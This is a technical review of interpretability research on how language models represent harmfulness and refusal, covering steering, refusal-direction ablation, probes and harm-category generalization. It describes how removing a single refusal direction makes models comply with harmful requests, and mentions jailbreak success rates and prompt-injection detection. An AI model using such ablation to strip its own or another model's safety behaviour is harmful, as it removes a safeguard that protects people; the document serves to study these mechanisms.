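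Steering tests whether a direction can change the model's behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A direction can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two internal signals is high, and both are high for harmful requests. Raising one signal makes the model refuse a harmless request, but with that signal removed the model still refuses harmful requests, because the other signal is high.

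### A direction that controls refusal

The best-known intervention result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Removal barely changed most scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, so it had not simply damaged the models.

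It is tempting to conclude that the direction represents harmfulness, since the team computed it as a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. But they computed many such directions, at different layers and tokens, and chose the one that worked best for controlling refusal. They also measured the model's replies, not its judgements about the requests. Suppose a model handles a request in steps:

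request → perceived harm → decision to refuse → reply

Raising either of the two middle quantities would produce refusals and lowering either would prevent them, so we can't tell from the refusal rate which one the direction controls. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions could represent concepts such as "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning.

The wording of the refusals doesn't settle the question either. When the team added the direction to Gemma 7B and asked for the health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. It may have represented the request as harmful, or it may have produced a typical reason for refusing because it was already refusing.

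A second outcome helps. If we also ask the model whether each request is harmful, the combination of results is more informative.

| Effect on refusals | Effect on harm judgements | What the direction probably affects |
|---|---|---|
| changes | change | something that both depend on, such as perceived harm or how alarming the request sounds |
| changes | no change | the decision to refuse, or the words of a refusal |
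| no change | change | a judgement the model does not use when deciding whether to refuse |
| no change | no change | neither, at the strength and place tested |

Zhao and colleagues tried to measure this second outcome with their reply inversion task. Reblitz-Richardson measured a related one, accuracy on moral judgements, and got different results in different models. In Olmo 3 7B, removing the refusal direction eliminated refusals, but accuracy was similar with the direction (73%) and without it (75%). In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the direction reduced accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. The direction that controls refusal in Llama therefore seems to affect moral judgement too. Harm judgements may not respond in the same way, but this result is a good reason to measure them separately in every model.

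Two directions can have a small cosine similarity and still act through largely the same parts of the network, so cosine similarity can't replace this comparison. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal directions by three methods and applied them at the same layer. The cosines between the directions were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections that carried one direction's effect also carried most of another's. Random sets with twice as many connections carried less than 10%. This is another reason not to rely on the cosine of about 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal.

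### Removing a harm direction at one layer

Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, removed a harm direction at one layer at a time to see where it mattered. They fitted a separate direction at each layer with Fisher's linear discriminant, which also accounts for how much activations vary within each class. They looked for the layer where harmful prompts' scores rose fastest, usually between layers 14 and 18. The test used 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refused.

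| Where they removed the direction | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| The layer with the fastest rise | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that the models' safety behaviour is determined around the middle layer. The fall of about 34 points there is good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but weaker evidence about where harm is represented, because removal at layers 4 and 30 might do little for other reasons. In Llama, harmful prompts score close to zero along the direction in the early layers, so there is little to remove at layer 4. Later layers can also recompute the removed information from the words of the prompt. By layer 30, the model may already have turned the information into a preference for certain opening words, which lies along other directions.

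The experiment also lacks a control direction. Removing one random direction out of 4,096 would probably have had little effect, so a more useful control would be a direction that separates prompts by something else, such as topic. If removing that direction also lowered refusals by 30 points, the result would not be specific to harm. The models still refused about 60% of the prompts, so most of their refusals did not depend on the direction at that layer.

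### Where harm becomes decodable and where refusal is written

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, separately examined the updates that attention and the MLP add to the residual stream. They studied 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To find where harm was decodable, they trained a linear probe on each update. To find where refusal arose, they translated the activation before and after each update into scores for possible next words and calculated

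refusal evidence = log(probability of refusal words / probability of compliance words)

An update "writes" refusal if it raises this number more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Suppose an MLP raises it from −1 to 3 for harmful prompts and from −4 to −3.5 for harmless ones. The increases are 4 and 0.5, and the difference between them, 3.5, is the MLP's harm-selective writing.

Averaged over layers, probes did better on the attention updates than on the MLP updates in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Most of the writing along the refusal direction came from the MLPs. This writing was stronger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model in all 18 pairs. It also moved towards the end of the network, with the last quarter of the layers contributing a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing in base models and 64% in instruction-tuned ones. Harm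 was no easier to decode after instruction tuning, which agrees with the earlier results on base models.

The finding about attention is less surprising given where the team read the activations. In the instruction-tuned models, they used the template token just before the answer. The activation there starts out the same for every prompt, so anything we might decode from it about the request, including its length or topic, has to arrive through attention first. Training the same probes to separate cooking questions from sports questions would show whether the early advantage of attention has anything to do with harm.

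The interventions are more informative. Weng and colleagues ran a model on a harmless prompt but replaced the attention updates in several layers with those from a matched harmful prompt. They then repeated this while resetting the MLP updates in some later layers to their original values. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts each model refused with its reasoning mode off.

| Model | No intervention | Attention updates from harmful prompts | The same, with later MLP updates reset |
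|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, the swapped attention updates caused refusals, and most of that effect passed through the later MLPs. In Qwen3.5-9B, the swap had no effect on refusals.

The team also ran two controls on those first three models, measuring refusal evidence instead of refusals. In a separate test on new prompts, resetting the later MLPs removed 27–83% of the effect. Resetting attention at the same layers removed at most 19%, and in two models it made the effect larger. Resetting randomly chosen later MLPs removed 30–84%, compared with 64–87% for the ones the team had selected. The evidence that later MLPs matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular layers do.

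However, the swapped updates contained everything that attention had gathered about the harmful prompt, including its wording. A model that refused because of alarming words could produce the same results. We could test this by swapping in attention updates from *harmless* prompts with alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process. If these caused as many refusals, the pathway would be responding to a prompt's wording.

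### What remains after removing one direction

An ablation tests whether a model needs some information only if it actually removes that information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that removing a probe's direction usually doesn't. His example uses an activation with two coordinates that both contain the label. Say that harmful prompts are at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (−1, −1), and that the probe happens to use only the first coordinate, so *v* = (1, 0). Ablation gives:

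| | Before | After | Old probe's score | Score of a new probe on the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

Removing the first coordinate breaks the old probe, but a new probe can still separate the classes perfectly using the second. If the rest of the model uses the first coordinate, its behaviour changes even though the information is still there. Its behaviour stays the same if it uses the second, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it never needed the information. In both cases, the experiment tests only whether the model depends on the first coordinate, which doesn't establish whether it depends on the label.

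Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained on formal tasks unrelated to harm. The networks had to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones (parity), the combined result of a series of permutations, or how deeply brackets were nested. Removing the probe's direction lowered a transformer's accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, but lowered the networks' accuracy on parity and permutations by at most 5%. In nearly every case, a new probe fitted after the removal was as accurate as the old one. On parity, probe accuracy in one network was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after refitting.

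He then removed whole subspaces by training a probe, removing its direction, and repeating this on what was left until no linear probe beat chance or he reached a limit. Removing that many directions can do damage regardless of what they encode, so he compared each result with the result of removing the same number of random directions. The losses below are percentages of the original accuracy above chance. For example, if chance is 50% and accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, the loss is 80%.

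| Task and model | Directions removed | Loss, probes' directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | about 96 of 128 | 95% | 0% |
| Permutations, small transformer | about 96 of 128 | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 93% | 59% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 71% | 2% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 256 of 768 | 89% | 1% |

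So the networks did need directions that had seemed unimportant when Jiang removed them one at a time. The random comparison matters in the fourth row because most of that 93% loss could come from deleting any 100 directions. The removal was often incomplete, especially in the two larger, pretrained models, where the probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. In one run, the network still solved the parity task after 23 removals had brought the probes down to chance, so linearly decodable information can be unnecessary at the layer we test.

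Repeating this with harm probes would require matched pairs of prompts. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts also differ in phrasing and topic, so the procedure would remove that information too, and a large change in behaviour might be due to its loss.

### Refitting harm probes

Llorente-Saguer ran a refit test on harm directions and seemingly got the opposite result. In four instruction-tuned models, he removed the difference-of-means direction from activations pooled across the prompt and fitted a new direction to what remained. The new direction had an average AUROC of 0.598 and was close to chance in the two Qwen models (0.516 and 0.540). When he used activations from the last token of the chat template instead, the average was 0.780. He concludes that each way of reading the activations concentrates the harm signal along one direction.

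Part of this drop follows from the method. Let *d* be the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activation, and let *v* be *d* divided by its length. After ablation, the difference between the averages is

*d* − (*d*·*v*)*v* = *d* − *d* = 0

The two classes now have the same average in every coordinate, so the same prompts cannot give a second difference-of-means direction. Llorente-Saguer fitted the new direction by optimising the ranking. This method can still use differences in the shape of the two distributions, but equalising the averages necessarily removes the largest cue for a linear classifier.

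Jiang removed the directions of trained probes, which can leave much of the difference between the averages in place. In his example, the averages differ by (2, 2). Removing the probe's direction, (1, 0), leaves a difference of (0, 2), while removing the difference-of-means direction leaves (0, 0). Refitting a probe on the same activations would therefore give different results depending on which direction was removed. Llorente-Saguer's low figure shows that his ablation removes most of what a linear probe could use, but it is weaker evidence that harm information is naturally more concentrated than the information in Jiang's tasks. Removing a logistic regression direction from the same harm activations and refitting would allow a fairer comparison.

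Llorente-Saguer also removed the direction only from saved activations, not while running the models, so his test does not show whether the models need it. He found that removing the direction found at the last template token from activations pooled across the prompt changed AUROC by at most 0.020. This suggests that an ablation at only the last token could leave much of the information about harm in earlier tokens, where attention in later layers could still use it.

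### Amnesic probing

If the removal succeeds, researchers can test whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the method that Jiang builds on. They removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT by repeatedly deleting probe directions. They then measured how the model's word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used the property.

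For harm, the natural task is to ask the model which requests are harmful. Suppose probes can recover both harmfulness and prompt length with 95% accuracy, and that we remove 20 directions in each condition. Invented results might look like this:

| Information removed | Accuracy of the model's harm judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 20 random directions | 88% |
| Prompt length | 87% |
| Harmfulness | 55% |

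Probes decode length and harmfulness equally well, but only removing the harmfulness direction has a much larger effect than removing random directions. This comparison is close to Harding's test for use, which also requires that probes for other properties, such as topic, still work after the removal.

A result of 88% in the last row would be harder to interpret. The model might not use the linearly decodable information at that layer, or it might use the same information at other tokens. It might also use a nonlinear encoding of that information, which this procedure does not remove. Jiang notes that nobody has a reliable way to remove every nonlinear trace of a property.

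### The subspace illusion

Interventions can also make a direction look important when the model doesn't normally use it. According to Jiang, Makelov and colleagues (2024) found that changing a subspace can alter the output as if a feature had changed, when the effect actually passes through a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation contains information about harm, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is zero for every ordinary prompt, but the model refuses whenever that coordinate rises above 1. Harmful prompts are at (2, 0) and harmless ones at (−2, 0), and the model refuses harmful prompts for some unrelated reason. The direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2 separates the two classes perfectly, since harmful prompts score √2 and harmless ones −√2.

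We then give a harmless prompt the score of a harmful one by changing its activation along *v*:

(−2, 0) + 2√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

The second coordinate is now 2, so the model refuses. This coordinate never varies on ordinary prompts, and the information about harm is in a different coordinate, which the model ignores. So although the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts and changes the behaviour, this is not strong evidence that the model uses it to represent harm.

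The difference-of-means direction in this example is (4, 0), and steering along it has no effect, which is the correct result. Directions that follow differences between prompts are therefore less likely to produce this illusion than directions chosen for their effect on the output. It also helps to check whether ordinary prompts produce activations similar to the altered ones. In the example, none produces an activation near (0, 2).

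### Steering strength

Steering results depend heavily on how far we push the activations. A very large push in any direction can change the model's answers, and it can turn them into nonsense, as pushing along the earliest Olmo 3 directions often did. A very small push may change nothing even if the direction matters.

Reblitz-Richardson encountered both problems with the reply inversion task. He found no effect in an early test and attributes this to the size of the direction. Later, steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But when he repeated the Llama test with pushes of matched size and a random direction as a control, the harm direction reversed none of the replies and moved them towards "safe". He therefore bases his causal claim on Qwen alone.

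This result also matters for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion, because they used the same kind of task. It does not refute their findings, which came from other models, but repeating their experiments with random directions of the same size would make those findings much more convincing.

### A checklist for interventions

Most of these problems can be caught with a few additional runs:

- Repeat the experiment with random directions of matched size. For steering, this means the same length and the same α. For ablation, it means the same number of directions, preferably ones along which the activations vary about as much. Jiang found that one probe direction varied no more than a random one, so removing it could hardly have had any effect. Include a direction for an unrelated property, such as cooking versus sport, because random directions are easy to beat.
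- Train a new probe on the activations after the ablation, both at the same layer and at later ones. If it recovers the labels, the ablation cannot show whether the model needs the information. A probe on later layers can also reveal whether the model has worked the information out again.
- Measure harm judgements as well as refusals, with the randomised answer letters and log-probabilities suggested for the reply inversion task. Include harmless requests with alarming words, since a direction for alarming language could affect both outcomes.
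- Ask unrelated questions under the same intervention, such as the one about the cake and the passport, or what 17 + 25 is. Those answers should change much less often than the harm judgements.

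## Checking whether harmfulness is one feature or several

Even if a model uses a direction to judge some requests, that direction may not cover every kind of harm. A model could detect violence, fraud and stalking separately without representing what they have in common. A probe trained on all three would not reveal this, because its single boundary can combine several unrelated features.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 2 for prompts about violence and the second is 2 for prompts about fraud. Violent requests are then at (2, 0), fraudulent ones at (0, 2) and everyday instructions at (0, 0). The probe

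score = violence + fraud − 1

gives both kinds of harmful request a score of 1 and everyday instructions a score of −1. Its boundary is a diagonal line that separates the classes perfectly, although violent and fraudulent requests share nothing. More categories make no difference, because in 4,096 dimensions each can have its own axis and the probe can add them all up.

This probe has two weaknesses that the standard experiment would not reveal. The probe flags harmless prompts on the topics it was trained on, so "Why do boxers wear gloves?" scores 1 if the model represents it on the violence axis. It also misses harmful prompts on new topics, so a request for help with stalking, which lies on a third axis, scores −1.

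### Fifty-five probes that point the same way

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) asked whether different kinds of harm share a component. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 subcategories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to distinguish 10 harmful questions from 10 Alpaca prompts, using the attention output at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Average accuracy on held-out data was 90%, but with sets this small, a 10% error rate amounts to about two prompts.

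The team then measured how many dimensions the probes span. They stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and gives each a value σ for how much of the vectors lies along it. The effective rank is the smallest *K* for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_*K*²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

Two probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an effective rank of 2, since each direction accounts for half the total squared weight. If the weights are instead (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the first direction accounts for 2/2.08, or 96%, so the effective rank is 1.

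In Llama, the effective rank of the 55 probes was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. If all the probes had the same length and every pair had the same cosine *c*, the first direction's share would be (1 + 54*c*)/55, so a share of 95% would require a cosine of about 0.95. The probes are therefore nearly parallel, whereas probes for unrelated topics in the two-dimensional example would be perpendicular.

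Part of the similarity between the directions for different harm categories comes from comparing every category with the same harmless prompts. Suppose violence, fraud and everyday instructions each have their own axis, at (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The directions from everyday instructions to the two harmful groups are (2, 0, −2) and (0, 2, −2). Their cosine is 0.5, although the harmful groups share no feature. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, most of which they compared with one harmless pool. Those values are hard to interpret as evidence of either shared or separate features.

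A common harmless set can't explain Shah and colleagues' result by itself, because cosines of 0.5 would give the first direction a share of only 51%. The harmful questions must have something else in common, which could be harm or their source and question form.

Several of the paper's other results suggest that harm is not the whole explanation:

- The 55 subcategories include tax planning, which is not usually harmful.
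- When the team scored words in other texts, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words. These included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".
- To test the probes on new data, the team took the highest of the 55 scores for each prompt. Average accuracy on HarmBench and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, was 65%. The probes detected HarmBench prompts well in Llama's middle layers, but much less well in Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

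A rank of 1 also doesn't mean a single direction contains all the information about harm. After the team removed each probe's direction, new probes were still 87% accurate on average. The small differences between the original probes did not match the dataset's 11 broad categories, but with 10 questions per probe, those differences may be mostly noise.

### Steering along the shared direction

Shah and colleagues also tested the shared direction by changing Llama's activations while it answered 100 harmful prompts. Another model judged 89% of the replies safe without any intervention. Removing either the shared direction or all 55 directions raised this to 91%. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the shared direction raised it to 100% and slightly lowered general knowledge scores. The subtraction also reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50% in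 Llama, but left it at 100% in Qwen.

The steering results show that the direction can affect Llama's replies, but they are weak evidence that it represents harm. If it represented how harmful a request seems, subtracting it should make the model *more* willing to answer harmful requests. The results may not match this prediction because singular value decomposition does not determine which way a direction points. Unless the team oriented it, subtracting it may have made requests seem more harmful. The paper also reports no comparison with random directions of the same size.

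### What is specific to each category

Even if different kinds of harm share a component, each may also have parts of its own. Zhao and colleagues had found that harm directions vary by category. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences matter. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic, such as "How do I use a stolen ID to file for someone's tax refund?" and "How do I file my own tax refund correctly?" They made 100 pairs for each of 11 categories and another 100 with the categories mixed.

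In three instruction-tuned models, the team computed a direction from each set, using the mixed set for a general direction, *g*. They then removed the part of each category's direction that lay along *g*, as in ablation, and called the rest the residual.

Averaging the directions for specific kinds of harm always produces a general direction, so finding one is not evidence that the model has a general harm feature. In the two-dimensional example, the model has no such feature, but averaging the violence direction (2, 0) and the fraud direction (0, 2) still gives a general direction of (1, 1). Subtracting that from the violence direction leaves a residual of (1, −1).

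The team added the residuals to activations while asking the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models answer "Certainly" much more often, while several others had little effect. The categories ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. This suggests that some kinds of harm have specific components that affect the model's judgement. But the task was adapted from Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task, so a residual that merely makes the word "Certainly" more likely could produce the same result.

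A further experiment gives some support for a general feature with specialised parts. Adding a residual at one layer usually moved activations at later layers towards the general direction, more than adding random perpendicular directions did. Later layers may therefore combine signals for particular kinds of harm into a common one. Alternatively, the directions may change between layers, so that vectors perpendicular at one layer are no longer perpendicular at the next.

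Anyone comparing categories should use the same tokens and pooling for each, since Llorente-Saguer found that the extraction method alone can rotate a direction by about 73°.

### The left-out-category test

A more direct way to look for a general feature is to train a probe on some categories of harm and test it on another. A probe that has learned only the topics in its training data should not detect harm on a new topic. The seven Olmo 3 category directions scored almost equally well on their own categories, but that could happen whether or not the categories share a feature.

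The choice of harmless prompts matters here too. In the three-dimensional example, a probe trained on violence has the direction (2, 0, −2). It gives fraudulent requests a score of 0 and everyday instructions a score of −4, so it passes the test by detecting everyday instructions. A harmless question about fraud would also score 0. Both training and testing therefore need harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, and the two sets should match in style.

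| What the activations contain | Trained categories, same-topic prompts | Left-out category, same-topic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only topics or dataset style | chance | chance |
| A separate harm feature for each category | high | chance |
| A general harm feature | high | high |

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this complete test on a full set of harm categories, but several have run parts of it.

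In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) held out one XSTest category at a time. AUROC was close to 1 for seven of the eight categories and 0.78 for discrimination. This is probably the closest published test, because XSTest includes safe prompts that resemble the unsafe ones. However, only some of its categories, such as privacy and discrimination, are kinds of harm. Others, such as homonyms, are kinds of wording, and the same is true of the groups that Tsatsos held out. Bosco and Srinivasan also held out each of 14 harm categories in BeaverTails and got an AUROC of 1.00, but the results from the untrained Olmo 3 show how easily a probe can detect BeaverTails prompts from their phrasing.

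In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the weights that most helped a model produce harmful answers in one category and set them to zero. This also substantially reduced harmful answers in other categories, even though they had excluded training examples that overlapped with the test category. So different kinds of harmful answer depend partly on the same weights. But the altered models could still recognise harmful requests, which suggests that the shared weights are used to produce harmful answers, not to recognise harm in a prompt.

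### Harmless prompts on the same topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested same-topic prompts but did not leave out a category. He adapted Llorente-Saguer's method, fitted difference-of-means directions to AdvBench and Alpaca in five models, and applied them to pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. The main set had 70 pairs.

| Classifier | AUROC, AdvBench against safe XSTest | AUROC, same-topic pairs | Pairs in the right order |
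|---|---|---|---|
| Directions in five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 83–93% |
| Text-only, single words and word pairs | 0.976 | 0.535 | 59% |
| Text-only, character strings | 0.987 | 0.567 | 70% |

At thresholds set on the original data, the directions flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 legitimate requests as harmful, but at most 3 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts. The directions therefore depended heavily on topic, as the union-of-topics explanation predicts. But topic can't explain why they ranked most pairs correctly, since both prompts in a pair have the same topic.

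Other training data gave much better results. Schwarz fitted directions to 3,008 separate requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, using a version of the difference of means that gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot. In the three models he tested, these directions had AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs and ordered every pair correctly. This is good evidence that the activations contain something beyond topic that generalizes to new prompts, but it does not show generalization to new categories. Text-only classifiers trained on the pairs themselves reached about 0.95, so the pairs still contained surface cues.

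A probe for a single category of harm can also be largely a topic detector. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on social media posts about self-harm. On one dataset, probes at the best layers had AUROCs of only 0.70 to 0.82, and the false positives were mostly harmless posts about the same topic, such as mental health advocacy.

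### A general concept or a common style

A component shared by many categories of harm could be a general concept of harm with specialised parts, as Park and colleagues' later-layer results suggest. It could also reflect the style of harmful-prompt datasets, which often contain blunt requests in a few standard forms.

In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, a linear classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from its activations with 86–89% accuracy, depending on the layer. Removing 16 directions that predicted the dataset changed the safety classifier's accuracy on left-out datasets by only 1.75 points overall. But accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, so the information about source and safety seems to overlap.

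Testing probes on a dataset left out of training helps check whether they rely on the style of their training datasets, though it does not test new kinds of harm. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) trained probes on six safety benchmarks and tested them on a seventh. Average AUROC was 0.842 for the best single-layer probes and 0.889 for probes that combined layers. Some of the signal therefore carries over between datasets, but it may reflect a style they share.

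*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) studied prompt injection and found both style and harm in the same activations. One direction transferred well between domains, but it also flagged 98% of harmless instructions inserted in the same way as the attacks, so it was mainly detecting inserted instructions. When the researchers kept the format fixed and varied only the goal, they could still separate malicious goals from harmless ones that had not appeared in training. The separation was weaker, but still clear, when the harmless goals also involved actions with outside effects.

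We could run the complete test for harmful requests on Park and colleagues' 1,100 category pairs. We would train a probe on ten categories, test it on the eleventh, and repeat this for every category, alongside a text-only baseline. The categories would be less likely to share a writing style if different people wrote the pairs for each one. However, Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so a probe for refusal would also pass unless the test set included harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.
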